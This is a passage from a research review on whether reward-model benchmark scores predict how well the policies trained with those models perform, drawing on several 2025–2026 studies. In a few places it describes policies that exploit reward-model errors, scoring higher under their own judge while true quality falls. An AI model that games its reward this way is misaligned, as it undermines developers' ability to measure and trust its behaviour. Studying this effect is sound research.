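If V is close to zero, the reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write, so the policy has little to learn from. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the average true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is measured on the starting policy. Dividing the variance by 1,000 therefore multiplies this minimum time by ten.

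Suppose a policy writes an excellent answer 10% of the time, an ordinary one 90% of the time, and an awful one almost never.

| Answer | Score from model P | Score from model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.52 | 1 |
| Ordinary | 0.50 | 0 |
| Awful | −1 | 0.5 |

P ranks all three pairs correctly, and Q gets one wrong. But P's variance is 0.000036 and Q's is 0.09, so the minimum training time is about 14 times as long with P. Which reward model is better for training depends on the initial policy. For a policy that starts out writing ordinary and awful answers equally often, P has the higher variance (0.56 against 0.06), and Q would push the policy towards the awful answers.

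The paper proves separately that Q trains faster, because a lower limit on training time doesn't establish this. The proof covers a simplified policy that stores a separate adjustable number for every possible answer. For such a policy, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly. Experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters fit the theory. In some, a learned reward model trained a better policy than the true reward did, as the preference reward had in the maze with the moved wall.

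Both sides of the dispute can use this result. Critics would call a low policy score for P another false negative, while defenders would say that a developer with the first policy and a limited budget should still choose Q.

### How well benchmarks predict trained policies

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a static test of reward models and compares scores on it with results from best-of-N selection and PPO training. The test has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users. This guards against a spurious correlation between reward-model and policy scores, which could arise if the two were tested on the same prompts.

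In five areas, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model must give the right one the highest score. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. In the four-answer example, K would pass this test and J would fail, so the format is closer to best-of-N selection than pairwise accuracy is. The sixth area has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The result there also depends on whether the reward model's scores differ more between right and wrong answers than among the right ones.

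Malik and colleagues tested more than 100 reward models. They report that benchmark scores correlate strongly with best-of-N results, but for PPO they claim only that the benchmark gives a helpful signal. One likely reason is that best-of-N selection leaves the policy unchanged, while PPO changes it until it writes answers unlike those in the benchmark. They also found that a policy could be much worse if its reward model was built on a language model of a different lineage. They conclude that choosing the top reward model on the leaderboard does not guarantee a good policy.

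*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models can recognise what a particular user wants. A language model wrote two answers to each of 2,830 questions, one that met the user's criteria and one that avoided them. Human raters gave both kinds of answer high marks for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. On the user's criteria, the first kind averaged about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5.

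They then used six reward models to select the best of 16 answers from a small language model with half a billion parameters, and to train that model with PPO. A larger language model scored the results against the users' criteria. The table shows scores averaged across the three subject areas. The small model scored 0.136 before selection or PPO training.

| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Best of 16 | After PPO |
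|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

Spearman's rank correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1 like Kendall's τ, was 0.26 between accuracy and best-of-16 results and 0.37 between accuracy and PPO results. Both correlations are weak by ordinary standards, and with only six reward models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. Ma and colleagues call the correlation strong, and it is higher than the 0.03 to 0.14 they measured for two earlier sets of personalised comparisons.

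Most of the mismatch comes from one reward model, InternLM2 1.8B, which was barely better than guessing yet came second in both uses. Without it, the correlations would be 0.7 and 0.9, so whether the benchmark looks nearly useless or very good depends on this one model. Ma and colleagues argue that their rankings are robust because each accuracy is based on about a thousand pairs per subject area. More pairs make each accuracy more precise, but they don't make up for having so few reward models.

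The PPO scores are doubtful too. Two reward models made the policy worse than it was before training. With Skywork 8B, the trained policy scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions and 0.02 on questions about society, although the reward model was more accurate on the society questions (72% against 67%). PPO normally includes a penalty for moving far from the starting policy, but Ma and colleagues set it to zero. Some policies may have learned to give answers that exploit errors in the reward model. If so, a different penalty could have changed the ranking.

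### When the most accurate judge is not the best trainer

A generative reward model is a language model that reads two answers and writes a verdict on which is better. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested such judges on short stories, using a language model as the hidden reward in the hidden-reward test. They trained this large judge on Reddit users' votes, froze it, and treated its verdicts as the true preferences. They then trained smaller judges on those verdicts, used these to train policies, and had the large judge rate the policies.

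The smaller judges were either answer-only judges, trained by supervised learning to output only a verdict, or thinking judges, trained by reinforcement learning to reason in writing first. Thinking judges were more accurate on fixed pairs at all five sizes tested.

Raychev and colleagues trained a policy by having it write two stories for each prompt, asking a judge which was better, and adjusting the policy towards the winner. They used online DPO (direct preference optimisation), which learns from these judgements without first turning them into numerical rewards. They rated the policy every ten steps on the Elo scale, where a 100-point lead means the large judge would prefer the higher-rated policy's story about 64% of the time.

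Answer-only judges produced the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings, and their average advantage over all eight was 126 points. Selecting between the two kinds of judge by static accuracy would have meant choosing the worse trainer in those seven settings. Accuracy also misranked two checkpoints from a single training run of a thinking judge. The checkpoint at 250 steps had an accuracy of 79.2% but trained a better policy than the one at 300 steps, which had an accuracy of 82.3%.

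Research since 2022 has found that a policy's score under its own reward model can keep rising while its quality falls. Raychev and colleagues saw this with a thinking judge and a policy of 4 billion parameters each. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating by its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating by the large judge fell from 803 to 501. The decline was enough to change which judge looked better:

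| Thinking judge | Accuracy on fixed pairs | Peak rating | Step 450 | Step 460 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the large judge's verdicts | 83% | 803 | 577 | 501 |
| Off the shelf | 60% | 542 | 414 | 542 |

At its peak, the trained judge's policy was 261 points ahead of the other judge's. It was 163 ahead at step 450 and 41 behind at step 460, so a benchmark that scored only the final policy would have ranked the trained judge first if training had ended at step 450 and second if it had ended at step 460. With answer-only judges, the trained one stayed ahead throughout, with a peak of 961 against 476.

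The peak also came at different steps for different policies, so no single stopping point would have suited all of them. Under the same thinking judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, and the two smallest near the end of the run. Reporting each policy's peak avoids this problem but amounts to tuning on the hidden reward.

These ratings come from single training runs, so some of the swings may be due to chance. The 95% intervals for the gap in peak ratings exclude zero in only five of the eight settings, and they don't account for variation between runs. The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, so the comparison can't show that reasoning itself caused the damage.

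A more basic concern is that nobody checked the large judge against people on stories written by the trained policies. It agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human stories, but the policies' stories can be very different. In one setting, 94% of those from the answer-only judge's best policy opened with the same line. The large judge is also an answer-only model from the same family as the smaller judges, so it may favor the same kinds of stories. Raychev and colleagues used a different large model to compare 80 pairs of stories, and it chose the answer-only policies' work 42 times, which is too close to half to be conclusive. The hidden reward defines the task on a simulated walker, but here it is another learned reward with errors that a policy can exploit.

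### Changing only the reward model

Several papers from 2026 try to isolate the effect of the reward model by keeping the rest of policy training the same. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a method for training generative reward models using a small number of human-written critiques. They compared it with three other methods, applying all four to the same language model, Gemma3-12B. They then used each reward model to train a policy, starting from the same 4-billion-parameter language model. Each policy was trained on prompts from the same source for 100 steps of GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several answers to each prompt.

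The static score below is an average over seven reward-model benchmarks. The policies are tested on IFEval, which uses programs to check whether answers follow exact instructions, and on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v2, which use a language model to compare answers with reference answers.

| Method used to train the reward model | Static score | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
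| None (starting policy) | – | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
| RC-GRPO | 66.6 | 83.6 | 40.2 | 18.9 |
| RM-NLHF | 67.2 | 84.1 | 40.4 | 19.7 |
| Correct verdicts only | 67.4 | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
| EnGRICH | 70.3 | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

Differences between these policies can't come from the starting model, the optimiser's code or the amount of training, or from the reward models' lineage, since all four are built on Gemma. The static score predicted the policies' performance well. The reward model with the highest static score produced the policy that did best on all three tests, and the one with the lowest produced the worst. The rankings differ only in the order of the middle two reward models, whose static scores are 0.2 apart.

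The comparison uses a single shared optimiser, so it can't show whether the order would hold with another. Li and colleagues also don't report the spread over repeated training runs. All four policies gained at least 3.6 points on Arena-Hard, but without a policy trained on a trivial reward, we can't tell how much of that came from what the reward models had learned. The training methods also differed in the data available to them. RC-GRPO needs human critiques, so its reward model learned from 12,000 pairs, while the others could draw on 60,000.

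Static scores predicted policy performance less well in a comparison of more varied reward models. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used several reward models to guide DPO, each time starting from the same 7-billion-parameter language model. ArmoRM, which outputs a number, averaged 79.1 on two static benchmarks, and RubricRM, which writes out criteria before its verdict, averaged 76.3. But the policy trained with ArmoRM had an average win rate of 42.2%, compared with 47.1% for the one trained with RubricRM and 40.3% for the starting policy. Chen and colleagues' own 8-billion-parameter reward model came first on both measures. Static scores may work best for comparing reward models of the same design, but two studies are too few to establish that.

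### Little room for improvement in a robot simulation

Even a well-controlled comparison is uninformative if no reward can change the policy much. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, trained models that take camera images of a robot and output a reward. One estimates how far the task has progressed, another classifies whether it is complete, and a third predicts which of two moments is closer to the goal. Starting from a policy trained by imitation, they ran PPO with each reward on simulated object-handling tasks. They also ran it with the true reward, which the simulator computes from information that the image-based models don't have.

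| Reward used for PPO | Success rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 55.6% | 3.3 |
| True reward | 60.7% | 1.9 |
| Progress, specialised model | 58.9% | 2.2 |
| Completion, specialised model | 57.0% | 2.2 |
| Comparison, specialised model | 56.6% | 1.2 |
| Completion, off-the-shelf model | 57.6% | 2.5 |
| Progress, off-the-shelf model | 54.4% | 2.5 |
| Comparison, off-the-shelf model | 53.3% | 1.2 |

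Training on the true reward raised success by only 5.1 percentage points, which leaves little room to distinguish between learned rewards. The standard deviations come from five rounds of evaluating a single trained policy, so they don't include variation between training runs. Even ignoring that variation, the policy trained on the best learned reward is only about 1.4 standard errors below the one trained on the true reward and 1.9 above the starting policy. As in the maze, the true reward's result isn't a strict upper limit.

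How often the reward model was queried had an effect of similar size, although it is unrelated to the quality of the reward. Querying the model takes time, so Wu and colleagues queried it only once every few steps and reused the result in between. With the specialised progress model, the success rate was 57.8% when they queried it every five steps, 58.9% every ten and 56.8% every sixteen. They compared it with three earlier progress models at an interval of ten steps, which suited their own model best. The strongest of the earlier models reached 57.4%, and a different interval might have closed the gap.

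The static scores were roughly consistent with how well the policies performed. Specialised training reduced the progress model's average error from 0.38 to 0.30, and the resulting policy's success rate was 4.6 percentage points higher. The training hardly changed the completion model's accuracy (69.2% before and 69.4% after), and the policies trained with the two versions of that model performed about equally well.

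But a static score, like a reward distance, depends on which policy generated the test data. Wu and colleagues measured the pairwise accuracy of the same frozen models on recordings from the starting policy and from policies trained further by reinforcement learning. The progress model's accuracy rose from 80% on the first set to 93% on the second, and the completion model's rose from 45% to 64%. Wu and colleagues attribute these increases to the trained policies reaching advanced and successful states more often.

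Experiments on real robots left far more room. For each of four tasks, Wu and colleagues recorded 60 attempts by a starting policy, scored them with a progress model, and retrained the policy by imitation with extra weight on the attempts that scored highest. They then gave each policy 60 trials:

| Task | Starting policy | Off-the-shelf model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 38% | 45% | 57% |
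| Stack a can on a cube | 43% | 32% | 55% |
| Open a drawer | 47% | 18% | 62% |
| Pull a tissue from a box | 8% | 95% | 88% |

On the drawer task, the success rates of policies trained with the two progress models differ by 43 percentage points, far more than chance would produce in 60 trials each. On the tissue task the order is reversed, but the gap of four successes could easily be luck. With policies that imitate selected recorded attempts, the policy's score therefore clearly separates the two reward models on at least one task. The same models might compare differently as rewards for PPO.
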